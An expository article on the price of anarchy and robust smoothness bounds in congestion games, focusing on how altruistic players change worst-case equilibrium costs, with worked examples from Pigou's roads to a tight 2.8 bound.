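# Robust price of anarchy with altruistic, spiteful and risk-averse players

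## Price of anarchy and smoothness in ordinary games

In game theory, the price of anarchy measures how much a group loses when its members each choose for themselves instead of following the plan that would serve the group best. It equals the cost of the worst stable outcome divided by the cost of the best possible outcome, so a price of 2 means that a stable outcome can cost the group twice as much as necessary. Elias Koutsoupias and Christos Papadimitriou proposed the ratio in 1999 for users competing for parallel network links, and researchers have since calculated it for road traffic, auctions, facility location and the sharing of infrastructure costs.

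Most of that work assumes players who care only about their own expected cost. Real people sometimes care about others, sometimes wish them ill, and often accept a higher expected cost to avoid risk. In *Altruism and Its Impact on the Price of Anarchy*, Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2014) studied how the guarantees change when players put some weight on the group's cost. In some classes of games the worst case gets worse as altruism grows, while in others it improves or stays the same. The tools needed to see why are easiest to learn with selfish players.

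### Pigou's two roads

The usual first example comes from the economist Arthur Pigou, who described it in 1920. So many drivers want to get from one town to another that no single driver affects the traffic. A wide road always takes one hour, and a narrow road takes x hours when a fraction x of the drivers uses it. The narrow road never takes longer than the wide one, so every driver has reason to take it, and when they all do, each spends an hour on it.

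Suppose somebody could assign the drivers to roads. With a fraction x on the narrow road and the rest on the wide one, the average travel time is x·x + (1−x)·1 = x² − x + 1. Sakos (2025) shows in *Lecture 15—Price of Anarchy* that this is smallest at x = 1/2, where it equals 3/4 of an hour. The price of anarchy is therefore 1 ÷ 3/4 = 4/3. Under the even split, half the drivers still spend an hour and the other half spend thirty minutes, so nobody is worse off. But this split is not stable, because anyone on the wide road can save half an hour by switching.

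The same ratio appears in Braess's paradox, where selfish choice hurts everybody. Two routes join the towns, and each consists of one road with delay x and one road with delay 1. Traffic splits evenly and every trip takes 1.5 hours. Adding a link with no delay between the midpoints of the two routes lets drivers combine the two roads with delay x. All of them do, and every trip then takes 2 hours, 4/3 as long as before.

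### Games, equilibria and the two ratios

A game in cost form consists of players, a set of strategies for each player, and a cost Cᵢ(s) for each player i that depends on the whole profile s, the list of everyone's choices. The social cost C(s) is the sum of the players' costs. Write s₋ᵢ for the choices of everyone except i. A profile s is a pure Nash equilibrium if no player can lower its own cost by changing its choice alone:

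Cᵢ(s) ≤ Cᵢ(s′ᵢ, s₋ᵢ) for every player i and every alternative s′ᵢ.

The price of anarchy is the social cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible social cost. The price of stability uses the best equilibrium instead. The two can differ, as a two-driver version of Pigou's example shows. Suppose the narrow road takes as many hours as it has drivers, and the wide road always takes two hours. If both drivers take the narrow road, each spends two hours and neither gains by switching, so this is an equilibrium with social cost 4. If one driver takes each road, neither gains by switching either, and the social cost is 3, which is the minimum. The price of anarchy is therefore 4/3 and the price of stability is 1. The price of stability matters when an authority can propose an equilibrium, because the players then have no reason to leave it.

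Both road examples are congestion games, a class that Robert Rosenthal defined in 1973. Each strategy is a subset of a shared set of resources, such as the roads that make up a route, and the cost of each resource depends only on how many players use it. A player's cost is the sum of the costs of the resources in its strategy. Links in a computer network and machines that process jobs can also be resources.

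A congestion game is atomic if each player has noticeable size, like the two drivers above, and nonatomic if the players form a continuum in which each is negligible, like Pigou's commuters. The nonatomic counterpart of a Nash equilibrium is a Wardrop equilibrium, a division of the traffic in which every route in use has the smallest available delay. When delays are continuous and never fall as traffic rises, a Wardrop equilibrium always exists and all of them have the same social cost, so the price of anarchy equals the price of stability. In atomic games, equilibria can have different social costs, as the two drivers show.

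Much of the theory concerns linear (also called affine) costs, of the form ax + b with a and b nonnegative. Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved that the exact worst case for nonatomic games with these costs is 4/3. Roughgarden later proved a more general result, which Sakos restates. For any class of delay functions, no network does worse than the worst two-road network of Pigou's type, which has delay c(x) on one road and the constant c(1) on the other. The worst case therefore depends heavily on the steepness of the delays and hardly at all on the shape of the network. It rises to about 1.63 with quadratic delays, and for polynomials of degree d it grows roughly as d/ln d.

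### When play does not settle

A guarantee about Nash equilibria is of little use if the players never reach one. Roughgarden (2015), in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy*, lists several reasons they might not. Players may fail to coordinate on one of several equilibria, a pure equilibrium may be computationally intractable to find, or, as in rock-paper-scissors, no pure equilibrium may exist. It therefore helps to have bounds for wider sets of outcomes.

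In a mixed Nash equilibrium each player randomizes independently, and no player can lower its expected cost by deviating. A correlated equilibrium drops the independence. One can picture a mediator who draws a whole profile from a publicly known distribution and privately recommends to each player its part; the distribution is a correlated equilibrium if each player does best to follow its recommendation, given what that recommendation reveals. A coarse correlated equilibrium asks for less. Each player decides before hearing the recommendation, and the only alternative is to commit to one fixed strategy. Formally, a distribution σ over profiles is a coarse correlated equilibrium if

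E[Cᵢ(s)] ≤ E[Cᵢ(s′ᵢ, s₋ᵢ)] for every player i and every fixed s′ᵢ,

with s drawn from σ on both sides.

Roughgarden gives an example of a coarse correlated equilibrium that is not a correlated equilibrium. Four players each pick one of six resources, numbered 0 to 5, and each player's cost is the number of players on the chosen resource. A coin toss selects either the even or the odd resources, and the players are then assigned at random to the three selected resources, two on one and one on each of the others. Each player's expected cost is 3/2. A player who instead commits in advance to a fixed resource has cost 1 if it is not selected and expected cost 2 if it is, since one other player uses it on average. The expected cost is again 3/2, so committing doesn't help and this distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium. But a player assigned to resource 0 knows that the odd resources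 are empty and can move to one of them at cost 1, so the distribution is not a correlated equilibrium. In the pure equilibria, all four players use different resources and each has a cost of only 1.

This weak notion is useful because of its link to learning. Suppose the players repeat the game many times. A player's regret is the amount by which its average cost exceeds the average cost of the best single strategy in hindsight, holding fixed what the others did. A no-regret learner is a player whose regret shrinks to zero as the number of rounds grows, and several simple algorithms guarantee this whatever the other players do. If every player is a no-regret learner, the frequencies of joint play approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria. A bound that holds for all coarse correlated equilibria therefore covers these learners even if their play cycles forever. Roughgarden gave a general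 way to prove such bounds.

### The smoothness argument

Call a game (λ, μ)-smooth if, for every two profiles s and o,

Σᵢ Cᵢ(oᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≤ λ·C(o) + μ·C(s).

The left side adds up the cost each player would have if it alone switched from its strategy in s to its strategy in o, while the others kept their strategies in s. Small values of λ and μ mean, loosely, that the others' choices can do only limited harm to any one player.

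Now let s be a pure Nash equilibrium and o an optimal profile, and suppose that λ > 0 and μ < 1. Then

C(s) = Σᵢ Cᵢ(s) ≤ Σᵢ Cᵢ(oᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≤ λ·C(o) + μ·C(s).

The equality is the definition of social cost, the first inequality is the equilibrium condition applied once to each player, and the second is smoothness. Moving μ·C(s) to the left and dividing by 1−μ gives

C(s) ≤ λ/(1−μ) · C(o).

So the price of anarchy is at most λ/(1−μ). The robust price of anarchy is the smallest value of λ/(1−μ) over all pairs (λ, μ) for which the game is smooth, which is the best bound provable by a smoothness argument.

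The proof uses very little of what a Nash equilibrium provides. It needs each player to have no gain from one particular deviation, oᵢ, and that deviation does not depend on s. A coarse correlated equilibrium rules out exactly such fixed deviations. Since the smoothness inequality holds at every profile, it also holds on average, and the same chain goes through with expectations:

E[C(s)] = Σᵢ E[Cᵢ(s)] ≤ Σᵢ E[Cᵢ(oᵢ, s₋ᵢ)] ≤ λ·C(o) + μ·E[C(s)].

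The bound comes out as before, with no loss.

For learners the calculation has one extra term. Over T rounds, player i's average cost is at most what it would have paid by always playing oᵢ, plus its regret Rᵢ. Summing over players and applying smoothness in every round gives

average social cost ≤ λ/(1−μ) · C(o) + (R₁ + … + Rₖ)/(1−μ),

where k is the number of players. As the regrets go to zero, so does the last term. The players need not know the game, share an algorithm or converge; low regret is enough, whatever its cause. Approximate equilibria work similarly. If no player can do better than to divide its cost by 1+ε, the bound becomes (1+ε)λ/(1−μ(1+ε)), provided that μ(1+ε) < 1.

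In games where players maximize payoffs Πᵢ and the goal is high welfare W, the smoothness inequality reverses to Σᵢ Πᵢ(oᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≥ λ·W(o) − μ·W(s), and every equilibrium achieves at least a fraction λ/(1+μ) of the maximum welfare.

The smoothness method does not work for some games. In network formation games, where players build links and incur an infinite cost if the network is disconnected, one player's switch to its optimal strategy may disconnect the network, so no finite λ and μ satisfy the smoothness condition. Smoothness can also give a bound that is too high. In atomic games on parallel links with linear costs, pure Nash equilibria never cost more than 4/3 times the optimum, but some mixed equilibria do, and a smoothness bound must also cover those.

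### Linear congestion games: from 4/3 to 5/2

For atomic congestion games with linear costs the argument gives 5/2. Let zₑ be the number of players on resource e in profile s, and yₑ the number in profile o. When a single player switches to its strategy in o, each resource it then uses carries at most zₑ + 1 players. Resource e belongs to the o-strategies of exactly yₑ players. Adding up,

Σᵢ Cᵢ(oᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≤ Σₑ [aₑ(zₑ + 1) + bₑ]·yₑ.

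What remains is to bound the product yₑ(zₑ + 1) by squares, because a resource with cost ax contributes ay² to the social cost of o and az² to that of s. Koutsoupias and Christodoulou, in *The price of anarchy of finite congestion games*, supplied the inequality: for all nonnegative integers y and z,

y(z + 1) ≤ (5/3)y² + (1/3)z².

It is quick to check. Multiply by 3 and collect terms, and the claim becomes z² − 3yz + 5y² − 3y ≥ 0. For y = 0 the left side is z². For y = 1 it is (z−1)(z−2), which is never negative when z is a whole number. For y ≥ 2 the quadratic in z has no real roots and stays positive. The constant terms bₑ cause no trouble, since by is less than (5/3)by. Hence

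Σᵢ Cᵢ(oᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≤ (5/3)·C(o) + (1/3)·C(s),

so λ = 5/3 and μ = 1/3, and λ/(1−μ) = (5/3)/(2/3) = 5/2.

No better constant is possible. Koutsoupias and Christodoulou construct a game with three or more players, arranged in a circle, and two resources hᵢ and gᵢ for each player i. Each resource's cost equals its load. Player i can use either its own pair, hᵢ and gᵢ, or the three resources gᵢ₊₁, hᵢ₋₁ and hᵢ₊₁. If everyone uses its own pair, each player has cost 2. If everyone uses the triple, each h carries two players and each g carries one, so each player has cost 1 + 2 + 2 = 5. A player who switched to its own pair would raise the load on hᵢ to 3 and on gᵢ to 2, and its cost would still be 5, so this profile is an equilibrium. Its total cost is 5/2 times the optimum. Every resource in it has y = 1 and z equal to 1 or 2, the values at which the inequality above becomes an equality.

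Awerbuch, Azar and Epstein (2005), in *The Price of Routing Unsplittable Flow*, independently proved the 5/2 bound for players of equal size and found that the exact value rises to about 2.618 when sizes may differ. Koutsoupias and Christodoulou's bound for mixed equilibria of equal-sized players is also about 2.618. They worked with expected loads, which need not be whole numbers, and the inequality with 5/3 and 1/3 fails between z = 1 and z = 2. Smoothness avoids this problem because it applies to each realized profile before averaging, and realized loads are whole numbers. The 5/2 bound therefore holds for mixed, correlated and coarse correlated equilibria, and for no-regret play in the long run.

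The gap between 4/3 and 5/2 comes from the "+1". In a nonatomic game a switching driver adds nothing to the load, so the product to bound is yz, for real numbers y and z. Since (y − z/2)² ≥ 0, we have yz ≤ y² + z²/4, which gives λ = 1, μ = 1/4 and the bound 4/3. *Price of Anarchy in Bernoulli Congestion Games with Affine Costs* (Cominetti, Scarsini and colleagues, 2019) connects the two values with a model in which each atomic player participates only with probability p, and the planner must also assign routes before knowing who will participate. The exact worst-case price of anarchy is 4/3 for every positive p up to 1/4, then rises to 5/2 at p = 1.

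The best equilibria of atomic linear games are much better than the worst. Christodoulou and Koutsoupias (2005) showed in *On the price of anarchy and stability of correlated equilibria of linear congestion games* that the price of stability is at most 1.6 and can reach about 1.577.

Roughgarden proved that, for congestion games with any set of allowed cost functions, the best smoothness bound equals the worst-case price of anarchy of pure Nash equilibria. The bound also covers learners, and this does not make it looser for the class as a whole. For a single game, though, it is often too pessimistic for players who reach a pure equilibrium.

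### One cost in two roles

In the three-line proof, the first inequality holds because each player i minimizes Cᵢ, and the equality at the start holds because the Cᵢ sum to the social cost. Roughgarden notes that the equality can be relaxed, since the proof still works if social cost is at most the sum of the players' costs. *When Smoothness is Not Enough* (Chandan, Paccagnan and Marden, 2019) shows that this relaxation is of limited use. If the sum of what the players minimize exceeds the social cost at every profile, the smoothness bound is valid but never tight, and if the sum is less than the social cost at even one profile, the argument does not apply.

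The results so far assume that each player minimizes exactly the cost that enters social cost. Chen and colleagues instead distinguish a player's direct cost, which the player bears, from its perceived cost, which the player minimizes, and they adjust the smoothness condition to match. The two costs are the same for a selfish player who judges costs correctly and is indifferent to risk.

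## Writing the players' regard for others into the game

The simplest way to model players who care about the group is to change what each player minimizes and leave the rest of the game alone. Chen and colleagues do this with one number per player, the altruism level αᵢ. Player i's perceived cost is

Pᵢ(s) = (1−αᵢ)·Cᵢ(s) + αᵢ·C(s).

At αᵢ = 0 the player is selfish, and at αᵢ = 1 the player minimizes social cost. Chen and colleagues call the new game the altruistic extension of the original. They trace the idea to the economist John Ledyard, who suggested a similar formula in 1997. *Internalization of Social Cost in Congestion Games* (Milchtaich, 2021) uses the same formula for payoffs, with r in place of α.

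When social cost is the plain sum of the players' costs, C already contains Cᵢ once, and the formula becomes

Pᵢ(s) = Cᵢ(s) + αᵢ·(the sum of everyone else's costs).

The altruism level α is then the weight a player puts on the others' total cost relative to their own. A driver with α = 1/4 will accept up to 15 extra minutes on the road to save the others an hour in total. In the two-driver game of the previous section, any positive α removes the bad equilibrium, in which both drivers take the narrow road. Each driver there perceives a cost of 2 + 2α. A driver who moves to the wide road still travels for two hours but cuts the other's trip to one, which lowers the perceived cost to 2 + α.

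Chen and colleagues want to learn whether altruism changes the outcome of games, and in which direction. A single parameter that works in almost any game is convenient for that purpose. They don't claim that the formula describes people accurately, but they do find some support for it in biology. Hamilton's rule predicts that an organism will help a relative when the benefit to the relative, multiplied by their degree of relatedness, exceeds the helper's own loss. Relatedness plays the same role here as α does in the driver's exchange rate.

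In this model, a player weighs the costs that others bear rather than the costs they perceive, so the regard is not recursive. A negative α represents spite, and some extensions give each pair of players its own weight.

### Converting between scales

Caragiannis, Kaklamanis and colleagues (2010), in *The Impact of Altruism on the Efficiency of Atomic Congestion Games*, put the weights on the player's own cost and on everyone else's:

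(1−ξ)·Cᵢ(s) + ξ·(C(s) − Cᵢ(s)).

Dividing by 1−ξ doesn't change which outcomes the player prefers, and it leaves Cᵢ plus ξ/(1−ξ) times the others' costs. The two models therefore agree when α = ξ/(1−ξ), or equivalently ξ = α/(1+α). Full altruism is α = 1, which corresponds to ξ = 1/2, while α = 1/2 is only partial altruism and corresponds to ξ = 1/3. Because the same number can mean different degrees of altruism, anyone comparing bounds from papers that use different scales has to convert first.

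The conversion works only up to ξ = 1/2. Above that, players care more about others than about themselves, and at ξ = 1 they ignore their own cost. Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2011), in *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games*, exclude this range because they take altruism to mean caring about others at most as much as about oneself. The selfishness level t, covered in a later section, converts to α by α = t/(1+t).

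### Players too small to change the total

The formula does not work for a continuum of drivers. No single driver affects the total travel time C, so the term α·C is the same whichever road the driver takes. Every driver with α below 1 would therefore behave selfishly, and a driver with α = 1 would be indifferent between all roads.

Chen and colleagues solve the problem by starting with a finite number of drivers and letting the number grow while the total traffic stays fixed. Let each driver have size δ, let fₑ be the traffic on road e including this driver, and let dₑ be the road's delay function. From the driver's perceived cost, subtract α times the social cost that the others would have if the driver stayed at home. The driver can't influence that amount, so subtracting it changes no decision. After rescaling, what remains is a sum over the roads on the driver's route of

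(1−α)·dₑ(fₑ) + α·[fₑ·dₑ(fₑ) − (fₑ−δ)·dₑ(fₑ−δ)]/δ.

As δ shrinks to zero, the fraction becomes the derivative of fₑ·dₑ(fₑ), which is dₑ(fₑ) + fₑ·d′ₑ(fₑ). The perceived cost of a road is therefore

dₑ(fₑ) + α·fₑ·d′ₑ(fₑ).

The second term is α times the marginal harm. A little more traffic slows each of the fₑ drivers on the road by an amount proportional to d′ₑ. The harm a driver does and the weight of that driver's own travel time in the total both shrink in proportion to the driver's size δ, so their ratio does not vanish in the limit. In Milchtaich's behavioural interpretation, drivers consider what would happen if a small but noticeable share of the population made the same choice. Po-An Chen and David Kempe had already used a cost of this kind in *Altruism, selfishness, and spite in traffic routing* (2008), where each driver's cost is the delay of the chosen route plus the weighted increase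 in other people's delay.

In Pigou's example, drivers now perceive the cost of the narrow road as x + αx, while the wide road still costs 1. Traffic settles where (1+α)x = 1, so a fraction 1/(1+α) of the drivers takes the narrow road. With α = 1, half of them take it, which is the optimal split. With α = 1/2, two thirds take it, and the average trip lasts 46 minutes and 40 seconds, compared with 45 minutes at the optimum and an hour when everyone is selfish.

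### Which cost to count as welfare

Although altruists minimize perceived cost, Chen and colleagues calculate the price of anarchy from the original social cost. They want to know how well the system performs, and the delay in a given traffic jam doesn't depend on how the drivers feel about it. This choice also keeps the optimum fixed as α changes, so altruism can affect the price of anarchy only by changing which outcomes are equilibria.

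For a finite game there is one case in which the choice makes no difference. If all n players have the same α and social cost is the plain sum of their costs, the perceived costs add up to

(1−α)·C(s) + n·α·C(s) = (1−α+αn)·C(s).

The factor is the same at every profile, so it cancels when one social cost is divided by another.

The factor doesn't cancel when players' altruism levels differ. Suppose player 1 is selfish and player 2 is fully altruistic. Their perceived costs are C₁ and C₁ + C₂, which sum to 2C₁ + C₂. A planner who minimized this sum would count the selfish player's cost twice and the altruist's once, in effect rewarding selfishness. The factor also doesn't cancel if social cost is less than the sum of the players' costs, which the model allows.

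In the nonatomic case, adding up perceived costs can distort the total even when all players are equally altruistic. If every driver in Pigou's example is fully altruistic, the perceived costs of the two roads add up to 2x² + (1−x), which is smallest when a quarter of the drivers take the narrow road. The average travel time is then 48 minutes and 45 seconds, compared with 45 minutes when the drivers split evenly.

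### Altruism as sensitivity to tolls

The term fₑ·d′ₑ(fₑ) is also the marginal-cost toll, which charges each driver for the delay they impose on everyone else. The idea goes back to Pigou. A selfish driver with toll sensitivity α, who values a unit of toll as much as α units of time, perceives the same cost as an α-altruist. *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games* (Brown, 2020) describes marginal-cost pricing as meant to induce an artificial altruism. If every driver has sensitivity 1, the equilibrium is optimal on any network.

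A planner has some control over the effective α in this reading, because doubling a toll doubles its effect on a driver of given sensitivity. In *Can Taxes Improve Congestion on All Networks?* (2019), the induced regard for others depends on both the toll and the driver's sensitivity, and at a value of 1 drivers weigh their effect on others correctly. A planner can't use one toll for everybody to bring drivers of different sensitivity to the same level of regard for others. Brown notes that marginal-cost pricing can cause more congestion than no toll if some drivers ignore the toll altogether.

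The equivalence holds for tolls that vary with traffic. Pigou's classical scheme instead fixes each toll at its value in the optimal solution, which is worth half an hour in the two-road example. If drivers have sensitivity 1/2, they take the narrow road until x + 1/4 = 1, so three quarters of them use it, compared with two thirds under the varying toll. At sensitivity 1, the two schemes give the same split of traffic.

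### Altruism as traffic under central control

If some drivers have α = 1 and the rest have α = 0, the altruists can be read as vehicles that a benevolent authority steers. If the authority commits to its routes first and the selfish drivers respond, this is a Stackelberg game. Chen and colleagues observe that the authority can reproduce any equilibrium between altruistic and selfish traffic by sending its vehicles where the altruists would have gone, because the selfish drivers then respond as before. An upper bound on the cost of the worst equilibrium with altruists therefore also bounds the cost when the authority routes its vehicles this way.

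If the authority controlled a quarter of the traffic in Pigou's example, it would send that quarter down the wide road. The selfish three quarters would take the narrow road, and the average trip would take 48 minutes and 45 seconds. Once the authority controls half the traffic, it can reach the optimum.

Chen and colleagues left open whether the correspondence also holds in the other direction. It doesn't for badly chosen plans, since an authority could send its quarter of the traffic down the narrow road and leave everyone with a one-hour trip, which altruists would never do. More importantly, an authority that moves first can anticipate how selfish drivers will respond, while an altruistic driver only weighs marginal harm at current traffic levels. The authority can always do as well as all-selfish traffic by sending its vehicles where selfish drivers would have gone. Altruists acting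 separately can't guarantee that. Brown proves that on some networks a partly altruistic population causes more congestion than an all-selfish one.

Recent work on self-driving cars uses both readings. Yi and Wei (2026), in *Routing Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks with Altruistic Autonomous Agents*, give each autonomous vehicle the perceived cost of a full altruist. They find that, if travel times are convex, the vehicles reach the same equilibrium as a fleet routed by a single planner. *When Altruism Meets Autonomy* (2026) uses the Stackelberg form to model a traffic bottleneck, where a central authority sets the proportion of its vehicles that bypass.

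### When a stable outcome exists

Congestion games may have no pure Nash equilibrium when players are unequally altruistic. Rosenthal proved that one always exists for selfish players by using a potential, a single function Φ that falls whenever a player makes a move that lowers its own cost. A finite game has a profile that minimizes Φ, and no player can gain by leaving it. If all players share the same α, then (1−α)·Φ + α·C is a potential for the altruistic game. If their levels differ, there may be no potential.

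Hoefer and Skopalik, in *Altruism in Atomic Congestion Games*, give an example with no stable profile, in which three selfish players and one full altruist choose between two identical resources. A resource's delay is 4 with one user, 8 with two, 9 with three and 11 with four. If each resource has two users, the social cost is 4 × 8 = 32, and the altruist moves because a three-one split costs only 27 + 4 = 31. A selfish player among the three can then cut its delay from 9 to 8 by moving to the other resource, which restores the even split. If all four share one resource, a selfish player leaves.

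The trouble comes from the shape of the delays. An altruist's perceived cost for a resource with n users is the amount the altruist adds to social cost, n·d(n) − (n−1)·d(n−1). Here the second user adds 12 and the third only 11, so a more crowded resource can have a lower perceived cost for an altruist. Convex delays rule this out, and earlier results by Milchtaich and others then guarantee a pure equilibrium in games where each player picks one resource. Convexity is not enough in networks, where a strategy is a path. Hoefer and Skopalik prove that with quadratic delays it is NP-hard to decide whether a pure equilibrium exists, so an efficient general test is unlikely.

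Linear delays are the favourable case, whatever the mix of altruism levels. For delays of the form aₑ·x, the social cost is the sum of aₑ·nₑ² over the resources, where nₑ is the number of users, and the potential is half the sum of aₑ·nₑ(nₑ+1). Hence

Φ(s) = ½·C(s) + ½·Σᵢ hᵢ(sᵢ),

where hᵢ(sᵢ) is the sum of the coefficients aₑ over the resources that player i uses. This last term depends only on the player's own choice. If player i changes strategy, the change in perceived cost is (1−αᵢ)·ΔΦ + αᵢ·ΔC, which equals

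(1+αᵢ)/2 · [ΔC + (1−αᵢ)/(1+αᵢ)·Δhᵢ].

The bracket is the change in one function that all players share,

Ψ(s) = C(s) + Σᵢ (1−αᵢ)/(1+αᵢ)·hᵢ(sᵢ).

Every improving move lowers Ψ, so a pure equilibrium exists and players who improve one at a time will reach one, though possibly after exponentially many moves. This still holds when delays have constant terms, because each term can be modeled as a private resource that only one player uses. If players have unequal sizes, a pure equilibrium can fail to exist even on parallel links with delay x, unless social cost weights each player's cost by its size.

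The robust bounds still apply when a game has no pure equilibrium, since every finite game has a mixed equilibrium and therefore a coarse correlated one. Existence is easier to establish in nonatomic games. Hoefer and Skopalik credit Chen and Kempe with proving that equilibria exist for any mix of altruism levels, even with some spite. For selfish and fully altruistic traffic, Yi and Wei guarantee an equilibrium by assuming only that travel times never fall as traffic rises and have a continuous derivative.

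### What a single weight leaves out

The linear model counts the players' total travel time, regardless of how it is divided among them. In the two-driver game, one driver spends two hours on the wide road so that the other can spend one on the narrow road. An altruist accepts this. A driver who dislikes inequality might go back to the narrow road, because both drivers would then take two hours and the switch doesn't lengthen that driver's own trip. Aversion to inequality can therefore restore the bad equilibrium that altruism had removed.

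The weight is also fixed in advance. Chen and colleagues describe models in which it varies, such as David Levine's, where players are more generous towards those they believe are altruists, and Matthew Rabin's, where players repay intentions they perceive as kind or hostile. Such models are better suited to explaining experiments than to worst-case analysis, because a player's perceived cost depends on beliefs about the other players, while a smoothness inequality requires a cost that the profile alone determines.

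## Proving a bound: altruists in linear congestion games

Roughgarden's proof works best when the costs that players minimize add up to the social cost. Altruists' perceived costs add up to more. If all n players have altruism level α, the sum is (1−α+αn)·C(s).

The proof is still valid if the players' perceived costs add up to more than the social cost, but the bound it gives is useless. If the left side of the smoothness inequality uses perceived costs, setting s = o makes that side (1−α+αn)·C(o), so λ + μ must be at least 1−α+αn. For 0 ≤ μ < 1, the bound λ/(1−μ) must then be at least 1−α+αn as well. With 100 players and α = 1/2, no proof of this kind can give a bound below 50.5, while the true price of anarchy for linear congestion games is 2.8.

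If all players have the same α, dividing all perceived costs by the common factor fixes the problem. When α differs between players, there is no common factor, so Chen and colleagues change the condition instead.

### A smoothness condition for altruists

Write C₋ᵢ(s) = C(s) − Cᵢ(s) for the part of the social cost that falls on players other than i. A game with altruism levels α = (α₁, …, αₙ) is (λ, μ, α)-smooth if, for every two profiles s and o,

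Σᵢ [Cᵢ(oᵢ, s₋ᵢ) + αᵢ·(C₋ᵢ(oᵢ, s₋ᵢ) − C₋ᵢ(s))] ≤ λ·C(o) + μ·C(s).

Player i's term on the left is the cost i would bear after switching to oᵢ, plus αᵢ times the change the switch causes in everyone else's costs. Because the term includes only the change in others' costs, the left side no longer grows with the number of players who care. At s = o the left side equals C(o), as it does for selfish players, and if every αᵢ is 0 the condition is Roughgarden's.

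The theorem is that if μ < 1, every coarse correlated equilibrium of the altruistic game has expected social cost at most λ/(1−μ) times the optimum. To prove it, let σ be such an equilibrium, draw s from σ, and let o be an optimal profile. No player gains by committing in advance to oᵢ, and altruists judge gains by perceived cost, so

E[Cᵢ(s) + αᵢ·C₋ᵢ(s)] ≤ E[Cᵢ(oᵢ, s₋ᵢ) + αᵢ·C₋ᵢ(oᵢ, s₋ᵢ)].

Now move the altruistic term from the left side to the right:

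E[Cᵢ(s)] ≤ E[Cᵢ(oᵢ, s₋ᵢ) + αᵢ·(C₋ᵢ(oᵢ, s₋ᵢ) − C₋ᵢ(s))].

Only direct costs remain on the left, and these add up to the social cost. Summing over the players and applying the smoothness condition at each profile gives E[C(s)] ≤ λ·C(o) + μ·E[C(s)], and solving for E[C(s)] finishes the proof. The proof does not require the players to have equal altruism levels.

The calculation from the selfish case still applies to repeated play, except that player i's average regret per round, Rᵢ, is measured in perceived cost. The average social cost exceeds λ/(1−μ)·C(o) by at most (R₁ + … + Rₙ)/(1−μ).

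The bound therefore holds in the long run for altruists who learn without regret, but they need more information than selfish learners do. To work out how much perceived cost another route would have saved, an altruistic driver must know how long it would have taken and how taking it would have affected other people's trips.

### The bound for linear delays

Suppose that every player has the same altruism level α and that delays are linear. Chen and colleagues show that we can then assume every delay is d(x) = x. Three resources with delay x that always appear together in strategies can replace one resource with delay 3x. Private resources replace constant terms, as in the existence proof above. Rescaling all the costs turns fractional coefficients into whole numbers.

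As before, let zₑ be the number of players on resource e in profile s, and yₑ the number in profile o. The social cost of s is the sum of zₑ² over all resources. Suppose one player switches from its strategy in s to its strategy in o.

- On a resource that the player joins, its own delay is z + 1, and each of the z players already there loses one unit. The contribution to the left side of the smoothness condition is (z + 1) + αz.
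- On a resource that the player leaves, each of the z − 1 others gains one unit. The contribution is −α(z−1).
- On a resource that belongs to both strategies, nothing changes and the player's delay is z. Counting it as if the player left and came back gives z + 1 + α, which is larger and so does no harm in an upper bound.

Resource e belongs to the o-strategies of yₑ players and to the s-strategies of zₑ players. Adding everything up, the left side of the smoothness condition is at most

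Σₑ [((1+α)zₑ + 1)·yₑ − α·zₑ(zₑ−1)].

It remains to bound each term by squares. For all nonnegative integers y and z, and for α between 0 and 1,

((1+α)z + 1)·y − α·z(z−1) ≤ (5+4α)/3·y² + (1−α)/3·z².

Both sides are linear in α, so if the inequality holds at α = 0 and at α = 1, it holds everywhere in between. At α = 0 it is the inequality of Koutsoupias and Christodoulou from the selfish case. At α = 1 it rearranges to

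z² − (2y+1)z + 3y² − y ≥ 0.

For y = 0 the left side is z(z−1), and for y = 1 it is (z−1)(z−2). Neither is negative when z is a whole number. For y ≥ 2 the quadratic in z has no real roots, so it is always positive.

So the game is smooth with λ = (5+4α)/3 and μ = (1−α)/3. Since 1−μ = (2+α)/3, the price of anarchy is at most

(5+4α)/(2+α).

The bound is 2.5 for selfish players, 2.8 at α = 1/2 and 3 at α = 1. As altruism grows, μ falls from 1/3 to 0, which alone would lower the bound, but λ rises from 5/3 to 3, so the bound increases overall.

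Caragiannis and colleagues proved this bound for pure Nash equilibria in 2010, writing it as (5−ξ)/(2−ξ), where ξ measures altruism on their own scale. They also showed that it is tight, using games in which each player picks a single resource and the ratios approach the bound without reaching it. Chen and colleagues noticed that the proof was implicitly a smoothness argument, so the bound also holds for coarse correlated equilibria and no-regret play.

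### A game that reaches the bound

Chen and colleagues also give a simpler worst case, with three players and six resources, that reaches the bound exactly. It differs from the circular game in the selfish case only in its delays. Each player i can still use either its own pair, hᵢ and gᵢ, or the three resources hᵢ₋₁, hᵢ₊₁ and gᵢ₊₁, counting around the circle. The g resources still have delay x, but the h resources have delay (1+α)x.

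With α = 1/2, each h has delay 1.5x. If all three players use their own pairs, each has a cost of 1.5 + 1 = 2.5. The social cost is then 7.5, which is optimal because a player using the triple has a cost of at least 4, even if no one else uses its resources.

If all three use their triples, each h carries two players and each g carries one. Each player's cost is 3 + 3 + 1 = 7, and the social cost is 21, which is 2.8 times the optimum. Every player's perceived cost is ½·7 + ½·21 = 14.

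Suppose one player goes back to its own pair. Its h now carries three players and its g two, so its own cost is 4.5 + 2 = 6.5. One of the other players still has a cost of 7, since the extra delay on one resource equals the reduction on another, and the last player's cost rises to 8. The social cost becomes 21.5, and the mover's perceived cost is ½·6.5 + ½·21.5 = 14. It has no reason to move, so the high-cost outcome is stable.

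Selfish players would leave this outcome, because 6.5 is less than 7. When the players are selfish, the optimum is the only pure Nash equilibrium, so the pure price of anarchy is 1. With the same roads and delays, it is 2.8 when the players give half weight to the group.

The example doesn't depend on the tie at 14. With a delay of 1.4x on the h resources, a player who moves reduces its own delay by 0.4 and adds 1 to the others' delay, which it counts as 0.5. It now strictly prefers to stay, and the total delay at equilibrium is still 2.75 times the optimum.

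### Why altruists stay put

A single formula explains the example. If m other players use a resource with delay x, the resource adds m + 1 to the delay of a player who uses it, and that player's presence adds one unit to the delay of each of the m others. The resource therefore has a perceived price of

(1+α)·m + 1.

When m other players use a resource, a selfish player perceives its cost as m + 1 and a full altruist perceives it as 2m + 1. Altruism raises the perceived cost of a shared resource but not of an empty one, so altruists will use more resources to share them with fewer players.

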